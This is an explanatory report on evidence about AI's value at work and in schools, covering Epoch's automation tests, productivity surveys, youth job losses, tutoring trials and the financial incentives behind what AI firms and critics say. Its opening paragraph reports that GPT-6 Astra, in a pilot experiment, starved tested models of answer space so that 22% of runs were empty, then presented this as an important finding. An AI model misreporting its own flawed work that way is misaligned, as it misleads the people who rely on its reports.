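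In the October round of tests reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, earning an average of 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about those models.

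In November, Epoch tested newer models, and again none met its standard for employees on any task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score closed half the gap to that standard in about a month, while OpenAI's did not change. The remaining gap may be the hardest to close. However, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analyzed a data center.

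AI that scores 82% may save much less than 82% of the labor, because someone still has to find and fix its mistakes. Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours. If she needs three hours to find the mistakes in an AI draft and four to fix them, the AI saves her three hours. If the drafts became reliable enough to use unchecked, she would save all ten. A small improvement can therefore be worth more to an employer when quality is already high than a large one when it is low. Epoch has already reached that point with basic charts, which it now partly automates. It dropped them from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got them right the first time. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered makes the remaining scores understate progress.

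Companies that stop checking AI output too early can make serious errors. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave government clients in Australia and Canada reports that contained many fabrications, according to Fortune (2026).

### Ordinary workers and their companies

Most people who use AI at work are not programmers at software companies. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) covers a July survey of 1,106 employed American adults about ten common office tasks. The polling firm Ipsos recruited the participants by random sampling.

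| | AI does part of the task | AI does most or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers say the task takes less time | 37% | 53% |
| Workers say the task takes more time | about 17% | about 17% |
| No change (the remainder) | about 46% | about 30% |

AI use ranged from 25% among people who maintain records to 57% among those who design software. Workers kept two-thirds of AI's output with minor edits or none. One in five said AI now does at least one task that a coworker or contractor used to do for them, a saving that employers can see in their costs.

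Companies report much smaller effects. In the survey behind the 1.4% productivity forecast mentioned earlier, Yotzov and colleagues questioned almost 6,000 executives between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, so about half of the forecast productivity gain would come from having fewer staff. About 60% expected no change in the number of employees, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*.

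Other surveys are a little more encouraging, partly because their questions differ. The accounting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives for its 2026 report. According to the trade publication People Matters, 56% had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and 12% had seen both. The other 32% presumably saw one or the other, so 44% had some benefit. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives and found large differences between firms that an average would hide.

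People Matters also cites a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers by the company Section. Among executives, 19% said AI saved them more than 12 hours a week, compared with 2% of non-managers, and 40% of non-managers said it saved them no time. Executives may actually save more, since they spend much of their time reading and writing. But they also approve AI budgets, so companies may be basing their purchases partly on the experience of the people AI helps most.

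Company accounts provide a check on these opinions. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports an analysis by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, of 493 companies, excluding the seven largest technology firms. He found that neither their profit margins nor their inflation-adjusted revenue per worker had risen. AI may still have had an effect, because a gain of 1% or 2% is easy to miss among changes in trade, wages and interest rates, and companies that compete hard may pass their savings on in lower prices. But the findings do mean that the largest customers are not yet earning visibly more from the AI they buy.

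### The claim that 95% of pilots earned nothing

In July 2025 a group at MIT called Project NANDA published *The GenAI Divide*, which said that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. News reports usually turned this into "95% of AI pilots fail," which became one of the most common arguments that AI is a bubble.

The group reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 managers at industry conferences. It reported that 60% of organizations had looked into AI tools built for a particular job, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had one in use that staff or executives credited with a lasting effect on productivity or profit. The remaining 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded, which is not unusual for new business software.

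Even the 5% figure is unreliable, because if it came from the 52 interviews, it would represent two or three organizations. People at conferences are not a random sample of managers, and Project NANDA relied on what interviewees remembered rather than on company accounts. It also reported that about 40% of organizations had adopted general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the headline left out. The group was developing technology for AI agents, the kind of product its report recommended.

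The number looks more credible because Yotzov and colleagues later got a similar one from a far better sample. But many pilots could have succeeded even if nine in ten executives saw no effect on their whole company. A tool that saved one department a tenth of its time would hardly change the productivity of a firm with twenty departments.

### Young workers and missing jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen searched the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company, for signs that AI was replacing workers. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall.

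The economists compared workers within the same firm, so a firm that cut all its hiring because of higher interest rates would not produce this result. A firm that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 and then stopped could produce it, but the economists found much the same pattern when they left out technology companies, which makes that explanation less likely without ruling it out. The fall was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do the work for them, rather than to help them or to learn.

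*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked their answers to government data on pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the study could rule out average effects larger than about 1% on either. Users said AI saved them around 3% of their time, and only 3% to 7% of that gain went into higher pay.

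The American and Danish results can both be right. Companies that need fewer people usually find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss someone, which affects young workers first. This would barely change an average over workers of all ages, most of whom already had jobs. The Danish data also end in 2024, before AI agents were good enough to take over long tasks.

The largest estimate, reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US. They extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in American white-collar jobs to the present and expected about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number was 31.9 million, a gap of 1.5 million, or 4.5%. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not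 being hired in the first place."

They also warned that AI may not explain the whole gap. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to more than 5% between March 2022 and mid-2023, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Many companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. The date of the peak supports these explanations, at least for the start of the decline, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few companies relied on AI for anything important. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would have kept growing as they did before the pandemic.

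Levanon (2026), an economist at Burning Glass, points to the end of growth in the American working-age population and changes in immigration policy as another cause of weak hiring. These could slow job growth everywhere, but they do not explain why office jobs fell while others increased.

The evidence from job advertisements is more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy it had hardly changed. Part of the decline may be due to the end of the 2021 hiring boom, which had raised the average, but the direction matches the Stanford result. AI has probably reduced hiring of young office workers, but it is not yet known whether it accounts for a tenth of the 1.5 million or most of it.

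### From large gains on tasks to small gains for companies

A worker who does one part of her job faster still has to do the rest at the old speed. If a share p of her working time goes to tasks that AI makes s times as fast, her whole job speeds up by:

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table shows how much more she gets done in the same hours.

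| Share of working time that AI speeds up | Those tasks go 1.25 times as fast | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% more | 11% more | 22% more |
| 40% | 9% more | 25% more | 56% more |
| 80% | 19% more | 67% more | 257% more |

In the first row, even a tenfold improvement raises her output by less than 25%. Her employer gains more from better models when they cover more of her work than when they do the same tasks faster.

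The formula also makes sense of METR's survey results. If AI made technical workers three times as fast on the tasks where they used it, and the value of their work rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2, the formula implies that AI covered between 43% and 75% of their work. That share is plausible for programmers in 2026, if their answers were accurate, but much too high for most other occupations.

The gains shrink further when measured across a whole company. Suppose half of a firm's staff use AI on a fifth of their work, and it cuts the time for that work by 30%. The firm saves 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3% of its working hours. If half of the saved time goes into something useful, productivity rises by 1.5%, almost exactly what the executives in Yotzov's survey expect over three years. A worker can therefore save 30% of her time on a task while her chief executive sees almost no gain.

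Companies lose some of the time AI saves because colleagues still work at their old pace. A programmer who writes code twice as fast may only lengthen the queue of code waiting for review. Companies can fix this by reorganizing, which can take many years, as it did with electric motors. Today's small gains for companies are therefore weak evidence about what AI will be worth to them in ten years.

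### What the gains are worth to AI companies

The table assumes that each of the 31.9 million white-collar workers in the Burning Glass estimate costs an employer $100,000 a year. It shows the most that employers would pay for AI if all the time it saved went into useful work.

| Working time saved | Worth per worker, per year | Worth across the United States | If the rest of the world gained in proportion to its output |
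|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3,000 | $96 billion | about $380 billion |
| 10% | $10,000 | $320 billion | about $1.3 trillion |
| 20% | $20,000 | $640 billion | about $2.6 trillion |

The independent estimates cited earlier put the revenue the industry needs in 2030 at $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion. For that much to come from these workers alone, AI would have to save them about a fifth of their time, and AI companies would have to collect the full value of that time. The table leaves out office staff in hospitals, factories and government, as well as consumers and anything entirely new that AI makes possible. But employers would want to keep a good part of the savings.

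If AI were responsible for all 1.5 million missing jobs, American employers would be saving about $150 billion a year on hiring. That would be more than OpenAI and Anthropic now earn worldwide, so it would easily justify what customers pay today, but it would be a small part of what is needed to pay for the data centers.

Skeptics can rightly cite the 3% figure from Denmark, the nine in ten executives who saw no effect, and the flat margins outside the technology industry. All three suggest that companies were gaining far less than the spending requires. The slowdown in METR's 2025 study does not help their case, because programmers have since replaced the tools it tested. The 95% claim does not help either, because little can be concluded from it.

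Optimists have the stronger case that AI's effects on work are improving. The ten programmers who took part in both METR trials probably went from losing time with AI to saving it in less than a year, and several of the more pessimistic studies collected their data before 2026. Optimists can also argue that customers would not have quadrupled their spending on Anthropic's models for no benefit, although the Section survey is a reason to ask which people in those companies benefited. They can't yet cite the missing jobs as evidence. Apollo's October 2026 figures, the most recent on whole companies, still favor the skeptics.

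## What studies show about AI's effects on learning

Students are among the heaviest users of generative AI. In a 2025 survey by the research organization RAND, 54% of American middle and high school students said they used it for school, according to *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that about 90% of 1,100 college students surveyed that year said they used it.

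Schools also buy AI. Their contracts are too scattered for a reliable total, but prices give a rough idea of the spending. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers online lessons, charges about $15 per student a year for its lessons and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. At that price, selling to all of the roughly 50 million students in American public schools would bring in $750 million a year, less than 1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic would earn annually at their third-quarter pace.

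Learning matters to investors mainly because of its later effects. People who get used to AI at school will probably want it at work, but employers will gain less from AI if their new staff never learned enough to notice its mistakes.

### Doing better with AI and knowing more afterwards

A student who does her homework with a chatbot may hand in better work without learning anything. To find out whether she learned, someone has to test her later without the chatbot.

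Bastani and colleagues did this at a large Turkish high school, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly 1,000 students in 50 classrooms took part in four 90-minute math sessions, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a review of the trial's methods. Each session had three parts:

1. A teacher reviewed a topic.
2. Students practiced problems on it. Depending on their classroom's random assignment, they used textbooks and notes, a plain chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4, or a tutoring version of the same chatbot. Teachers had written hints for the tutoring version, which withheld the answers.
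3. All the students took an exam on the same topic without any help.

The table turns the results into marks by supposing that students with textbooks scored 30 out of 100 both times.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 30 | 30 |
| Plain chatbot | 44 (48% higher) | 25 (17% lower) |
| Tutoring chatbot | 68 (127% higher) | About 30 (no clear difference) |

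Both chatbots would have looked like a great success to a teacher who saw only the practice scores. Students with the plain chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version overestimated their exam performance. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial also overestimated their own speed.

Many students asked the plain chatbot for the answers, which probably explains much of the loss. GPT-4 also got many of the problems wrong, which a 2026 model would rarely do. The exam came right after practice, so the trial can't show whether the harm lasted.

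Anthropic's own researchers found a similar loss among adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers, most of them early in their careers, to complete a task with a programming library they did not know. Half of them could use an AI assistant. On a quiz a few minutes later, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Engineers who asked the AI to explain things scored much better than those who let it write the code. However, the engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious.

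Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who review research on AI in education at Stanford University, describe a study that found the same pattern in everyday schoolwork. It analyzed an online math platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, students spent less time on word problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which they could not. They also did worse on word problems relative to graph problems on supervised tests. Since the same students faced both kinds of problem, a general decline in effort or ability would not produce this gap.

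These results seem to support chatbots that hold back the answer, but later trials complicate that advice. In one that Walker and colleagues review, 199 American college students practiced with a chatbot that either gave the answer and an explanation immediately or offered encouragement and hints first. Those who got the answer immediately did better on the test. In Fischer, Rau and Rilke's *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam and were paid for good scores. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first.

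Motivation may explain part of the disagreement between studies. College students working for money want to understand the answer, while a teenager in a compulsory math class may only want to be finished. Seeing the answer is probably less harmful than being able to skip the thinking.

### Four trials in ordinary classes

Most early experiments lasted an hour or two, but in 2026 researchers published several that ran for a term or longer.

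#### Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 schools. The researchers randomly chose half the math classrooms in each school and grade to use Gemini, in a tutoring mode, for two of their four weekly math lessons. Teachers planned these lessons, and students worked in pairs on a shared device. After eight weeks of lessons, students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than students in the other classrooms on a test written by an outside firm. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be very small or almost twice as large.

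Google and Fab AI equate the eight-week gain in Sierra Leone with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. The estimate is so large because students in low- and middle-income countries usually learn little in a year, only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, as these figures imply. Accelerate, an American research organization, counts 0.11 standard deviations as about three months of learning, which would make the same gain about seven months.

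Stronger students gained the most. By the trial's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who started equally far below average gained about 0.06. Because the control classrooms continued with ordinary lessons, the trial cannot separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of pair work, tablets and a more carefully planned lesson.

#### Tennessee

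Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed 18 middle schools for two years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial math sessions. The other grades continued with their usual help, which often included other math software. Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.14 for students who took part throughout the second year.

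Earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor are about the same per hour of practice, so Khanmigo, the AI tutor, may have added little or nothing. Students could hardly have gained much from it, since half of them sent it no messages on at least two-thirds of the days they practiced. The typical student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a math question or a step of reasoning, and most of the rest were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested prompts. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, had already called the tutor a "non-event" for most students, according to Chalkbeat, an education news site.

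Human tutoring shows what a better AI tutor might be worth. It raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average and often costs several thousand dollars per student a year. If an AI tutor had nearly the same effect, schools might pay $500 per student a year for it. Even if all American public schools did so, they would spend $25 billion a year, about 1% of the $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion that AI must earn by 2030, according to independent estimates.

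#### University of Maryland

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 students and 30 instructors in the fall of 2025. The researchers randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add an AI tutor, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to their course websites. Among sections of the same course, students with access to the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and participation in online course activities 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, though the statistical evidence for this result was weaker. The drop was more than twice as large for first-generation college students as for others.

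Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that these effects are hard to believe, because only about 15% of the students ever opened the tutor. Around 40% of those who opened it used it for a single session. If the students who opened it accounted for the whole fall in grades, each would have had to drop about 2.5 standard deviations, from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%.

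Something else must have lowered the grades, if anything did. Offering an official tutor may have led students to think AI was acceptable and use ChatGPT more, or some instructors may have run their courses differently. Chance is also a serious possibility with only 30 instructors, since each sets the assignments and grading standard for a whole class. Bartanen is right that the trial provides little evidence about tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the tool in the mode that guides students toward an answer instead of giving it.

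#### Nineteen universities

In a larger trial, instructors designed the AI tools themselves. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, worked with 42 instructors of statistics, data analysis and similar subjects, and randomly assigned each class to start using its instructor's tools immediately or a term later. The tools included coaching agents, practice-question generators and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers compared scores on supervised exams with the same classes' scores in earlier years.

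Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers compared individual students and by 0.26 when they compared class averages. The class average is the safer estimate because the individual comparison leaves out students in the AI classes who did not agree to share their data. If weaker students refused more often, the AI classes would look better than they were. The researchers also excluded classes whose exams students could have taken with AI, which is sensible, but they had not announced this rule in advance.

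### Why the results differ

| Trial | How much students used the AI | Effect on scores or grades (standard deviations) | Where a middling student would end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | +0.26 | 60th percentile |
| Tennessee, per school year | Nearly all tried it, most seldom used it | +0.06 to +0.08 | 52nd or 53rd percentile |
| University of Maryland, one term | About 15% ever used it | –0.37 | 36th percentile |
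| 19 universities, one term | Uneven, according to half the instructors | +0.26 to +0.32 | 60th to 63rd percentile |

The studies differ most clearly in whether a teacher had built the AI into the course. In Sierra Leone, teachers wrote the opening prompts, and students used Gemini because the lesson called for it. In Tennessee, students had to choose to click a chat icon when they were stuck. In Maryland, most instructors left an unfamiliar tool on its default setting.

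The results probably also depended on what the AI replaced. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so an AI tutor had more room to improve on the ordinary lesson. In Tennessee, the alternatives were small-group teaching and other math software. The trials also measured somewhat different outcomes. The Maryland trial used final grades, which included coursework, while the other three used tests.

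Other studies suggest that low use is the main obstacle. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading program in elementary schools. Nearly half the children left to use the program alone never did, even though time was set aside for it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding a human tutor to encourage them raised use by one to four minutes a week.

Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a more popular product, Goblins, which lets students talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Half of 6,000 Arizona middle schoolers solved at least two problems a week with it over a school year. These students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less, but they were not randomly assigned, and more motivated students may have practiced more.

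Rules on how students use AI can also help them learn. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Walker and colleagues tested AI help on more than 6,000 middle schoolers in one Tennessee district. A week later, students who had used AI did significantly better on the material they had practiced only if the software had made them answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

When students do sit through a tutoring session, AI seems to teach reasonably well. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. Its standard for equivalence was loose, allowing a difference of up to 0.25 standard deviations either way, about the size of the whole effect in Sierra Leone.

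A company can add a million AI tutoring accounts at little cost, but the largest learning gains came from classes in which teachers spent time planning how to use the AI. AI tutoring may therefore not grow as easily as ordinary software. If it works only in this way, it will sell as a teaching aid and will not save schools much labor.

### How little researchers know

The review by Walker and colleagues, which Stanford published in November 2026, covers 1,686 papers on AI in education. Only 52 met its standard for strong evidence of cause and effect, though many of the others were not designed to measure an effect. Of the 868 papers added for this edition, 201 used a suitable design, and only 32 of those met the standard.

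Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than to produce work, but that neither use helps consistently. Students often enjoy learning with AI more, even when they do not learn more. The reviewers found no studies that could show whether gains last beyond the short term, and the follow-up tests they describe came about a week later at most. Several of the 52 papers they reviewed report very small studies, including one with 20 students and another with 22 programmers, which are too few to detect anything except a very large effect.

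There is even less evidence on teachers' use of AI, with 12 papers. In England, AI cut the time teachers spent preparing lessons without any detectable loss of quality. But when researchers gave secondary school teachers in Turkey an AI tool, their students became less motivated, even though nobody had told them the teachers were using it. Average test scores did not change significantly, but scores fell among students of the weaker teachers.

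*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) became famous despite having only 54 participants. Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT asked them to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while recording their brain activity with scalp electrodes. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions as they wrote, and many could not quote from their own essays afterwards. Headlines soon said that ChatGPT was rotting people's brains, although the researchers had asked journalists to avoid such language.

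The recordings show that people do less mental work on an essay when a machine writes part of it. This is unsurprising and is not a sign of damage, since a calculator would presumably have a similar effect on someone doing long division. The more worrying claim is that people who had used ChatGPT did worse when they later wrote without it. That comparison comes from a final session with only 18 people, nine of whom were switching from ChatGPT to no help. The first edition of the Stanford review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) included the study among its 20 strong papers because of its design, which used random assignment, but the sample is still small.

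School officials have had to decide whether to allow AI before better evidence arrives. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Six months earlier, Fesler and colleagues had found no strong studies of AI's effects on students in American schools. The Tennessee trial came out in August, but AI may not have caused any of the small gains it found.

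That evidence makes waiting defensible, since students will lose little if gains are as small as in Tennessee. Districts that buy AI tutors for everyone are relying on the same few studies. But schools can enforce a ban most easily during supervised lessons, where the better trials found gains, and can hardly enforce one at home, where students can have a chatbot do their homework.

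## How financial stakes shape what developers and critics say

Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares in November 2026. News that lowered that valuation by 1% would cost shareholders $15 billion. METR's 2025 trial, which found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, paid them $150 an hour for 246 tasks. At roughly two hours a task, that is about $75,000. The shareholders' loss would be about 200,000 times as large.

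A study can take billions of dollars off a company's value by changing investors' expectations only slightly. Suppose a company will be worth $2 trillion if AI can do a large share of office work and $1 trillion if it can't, and investors think the two equally likely. They will value it at $1.5 trillion. If a study persuades them that the chance is 48.5% instead of 50%, the company loses $15 billion in value. In practice, single studies seldom move a share price measurably, since investors trust few of them. But the amounts at stake help explain why people argue so fiercely over AI findings that, in another industry, would interest only specialists.

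Many people besides the founders have a financial stake in AI companies. An employee with $5 million of shares loses $50,000 when the price falls 1%. Parekh notes that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's share sale, with twenty other banks. Goldman was also the lead bank on SpaceX's and OpenAI's filings. The Anthropic sale raised $81.3 billion, so a fee of even half a percent would be about $400 million. Goldman and Morgan Stanley also publish widely quoted estimates of what AI will earn.

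### What developers tell each audience

Developers have to please groups that want opposite things. Investors need AI to replace a great deal of paid work, because much of the revenue would have to come from doing so, and many employers buy it for that purpose. Workers, legislators and school boards would rather hear that AI will help people do their jobs, and they can slow the industry through strikes, laws and opposition to data centers.

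In *A practical guide to the looming(?) AI bubble*, Kotran calculates that AI would have to take over 15% to 33% of American labor income within about five years if labor savings alone had to justify the investment. This estimate is too high because it compares revenue from the whole world with American labor income alone. If every country contributed in proportion to its output, the share would be nearer 4% to 8%. Most companies would not want to announce even that share to their customers' employees.

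In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion, according to *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026). That is about twice what all American employers pay their workers in a year. Analysts saw the figure as partly advertising, according to *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026). Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* describes a CNBC report from the same month that the company's prospectus would also warn investors about public hostility to AI. The two messages are hard to combine, because promising to do trillions of dollars' worth of people's work is likely to provoke some hostility.

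The best-known executives have settled on different ways of talking about jobs.

| Date | Speaker | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years |
| May 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | People will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI, not to AI |
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Whole classes of jobs" will go away, but the world will get much richer |
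| June 2025 | Huang | He disagrees with "almost everything" Amodei says |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Repeated his forecast about entry-level jobs |
| February 2026 | Altman | Some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and some displacement is real |

Each position suits the speaker's business. Nvidia sells chips to every developer and needs governments to approve data centers and exports, so Huang gains from reassuring people. Amodei's warning, which sounds like an admission, also describes a product that can do the work of a new graduate, and employers would pay a lot for that. It fits Anthropic's reputation as the cautious developer too. Huang complained in June 2025 that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this.

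Amodei did make one suggestion that would have cost his company money. In the same May 2025 interview, he proposed a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, which the government would redistribute, and said it was not in his economic interest. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, the tax would come to about $2 billion a year. His rivals would also have to pay, and Anthropic would owe nothing unless a legislature passed the tax, but a purely commercial message would not have included the proposal.

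Altman has also made a concession that may have helped him. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that he told CNBC in June 2026 that companies' worries about cost were "the most fair criticism of AI so far." Anthropic had filed its first paperwork for an IPO hours earlier. Those worries threatened Anthropic more than OpenAI because it depends more on corporate customers who pay by usage.

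The executives may also believe what they say. People who think AI will change everything are more likely to found AI companies, so their belief may have come before their shares. Sincerity wouldn't make their forecasts correct, and outsiders can't test it. Amodei's forecast is easier to test because its five-year period ends in May 2030.

### What companies admit to shareholders

American companies that sell shares to the public must describe what could go wrong, and investors can sue them over important risks they left out. Anthropic's prospectus spends 69,800 words on risks, about 30% of the document, against 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Some of the warnings contradict what AI companies prefer to say elsewhere:

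- Anthropic says that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It also says that its success depends on building the best models, and Mills points out that the two could conflict.
- It warns that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries," as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes it.
- It lists public backlash and local opposition to data centers as threats to the business (Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).
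- It expects its revenue growth to slow, possibly significantly, and warns that overestimating demand could leave it paying for idle equipment.
- In its own filing, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, SpaceX warns that if it handles concerns about responsible AI badly, public confidence could suffer and customers could adopt its AI products more slowly.

A long list of risks in an IPO filing is weak evidence of candor. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Listing a risk is an easy way to protect against lawsuits, so lawyers have good reason to include it. Disclosing risks also suits Anthropic's brand. Ortutay observes that the enormous risk of AI, combined with its potential, is in some ways the company's main selling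 point.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing closely and concludes that it plays down the danger. He writes that Anthropic mentions the threat to human survival only briefly and in the passive voice, and wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. This is compatible with Ortutay's view, since a company can devote 93 pages to risks and still describe the worst of them mildly.

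The prospectus's omissions are more revealing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that it discusses job displacement only as a financial risk to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once, briefly, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop using. Yet earlier in 2026 Anthropic's own researchers had reported that engineers who used AI on an unfamiliar programming task learned less than those who did not. A shareholder could reasonably want to know that, since customers may later regret buying AI if their staff lose skills.

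Chakravorti has a stake of his own, which the article discloses. He is the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School and created a register of 103 harms from AI with the charity Oxfam. He proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement," and suggests his register as a guide to what belongs in it. Of his three examples, only the one about Kenyan workers who labeled toxic text for OpenAI concerns generative AI. The others involve a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and a system that helps Polish doctors examine patients. His point about deskilling still holds because it rests on the contents of the prospectus, which anyone can search.

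### Employers who blame AI for layoffs

A company that cuts staff because its sales are falling can tell investors to expect higher profits instead of lower ones by saying that AI now does the work. Employers therefore have a reason to credit AI with layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice that people have started to call "AI washing."

Amazon gave two accounts of the same layoffs. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce. In October the company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs and, in its message to employees, called AI the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later Jassy told analysts that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least," and attributed them to culture, by which he meant too many layers of management.

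In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that an AI assistant built on OpenAI's models was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told interviewers how much the workforce had shrunk, mostly because Klarna had stopped replacing people who left. In May 2025 he said that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting human agents again. For much of this period Klarna was preparing to sell shares in New York, which gave it a strong reason to present itself as an AI success.

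Employers' financial interests can also distort layoff counts that rely on their explanations. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tallies the reasons American employers give when they announce job cuts. In 2025 they attributed about 55,000 of roughly 1.2 million cuts to AI, or less than 5%. Some employers probably exaggerated AI's role, while others may have had reasons to keep quiet about it, such as a union contract or a local legislator. New York State added a question about automation to its official layoff notices in March 2025, and according to press reports no company had ticked the box by early 2026. A company can describe the same layoffs quite differently to the state and to investors.

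### What critics have to gain

Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have the most direct interest in bad news. At the end of September 2025, Michael Burry's fund held options to sell about $1.1 billion of shares in Nvidia and the software company Palantir. The options cost far less than that, and Burry said he paid $9.2 million for the Palantir ones. The fund disclosed these bets in early November. About a week later, he accused the large technology companies of understating depreciation. This would hurt Nvidia if investors believed it, because companies may buy fewer chips if the chips look less profitable. Later that month he started a newsletter at $379 a year.

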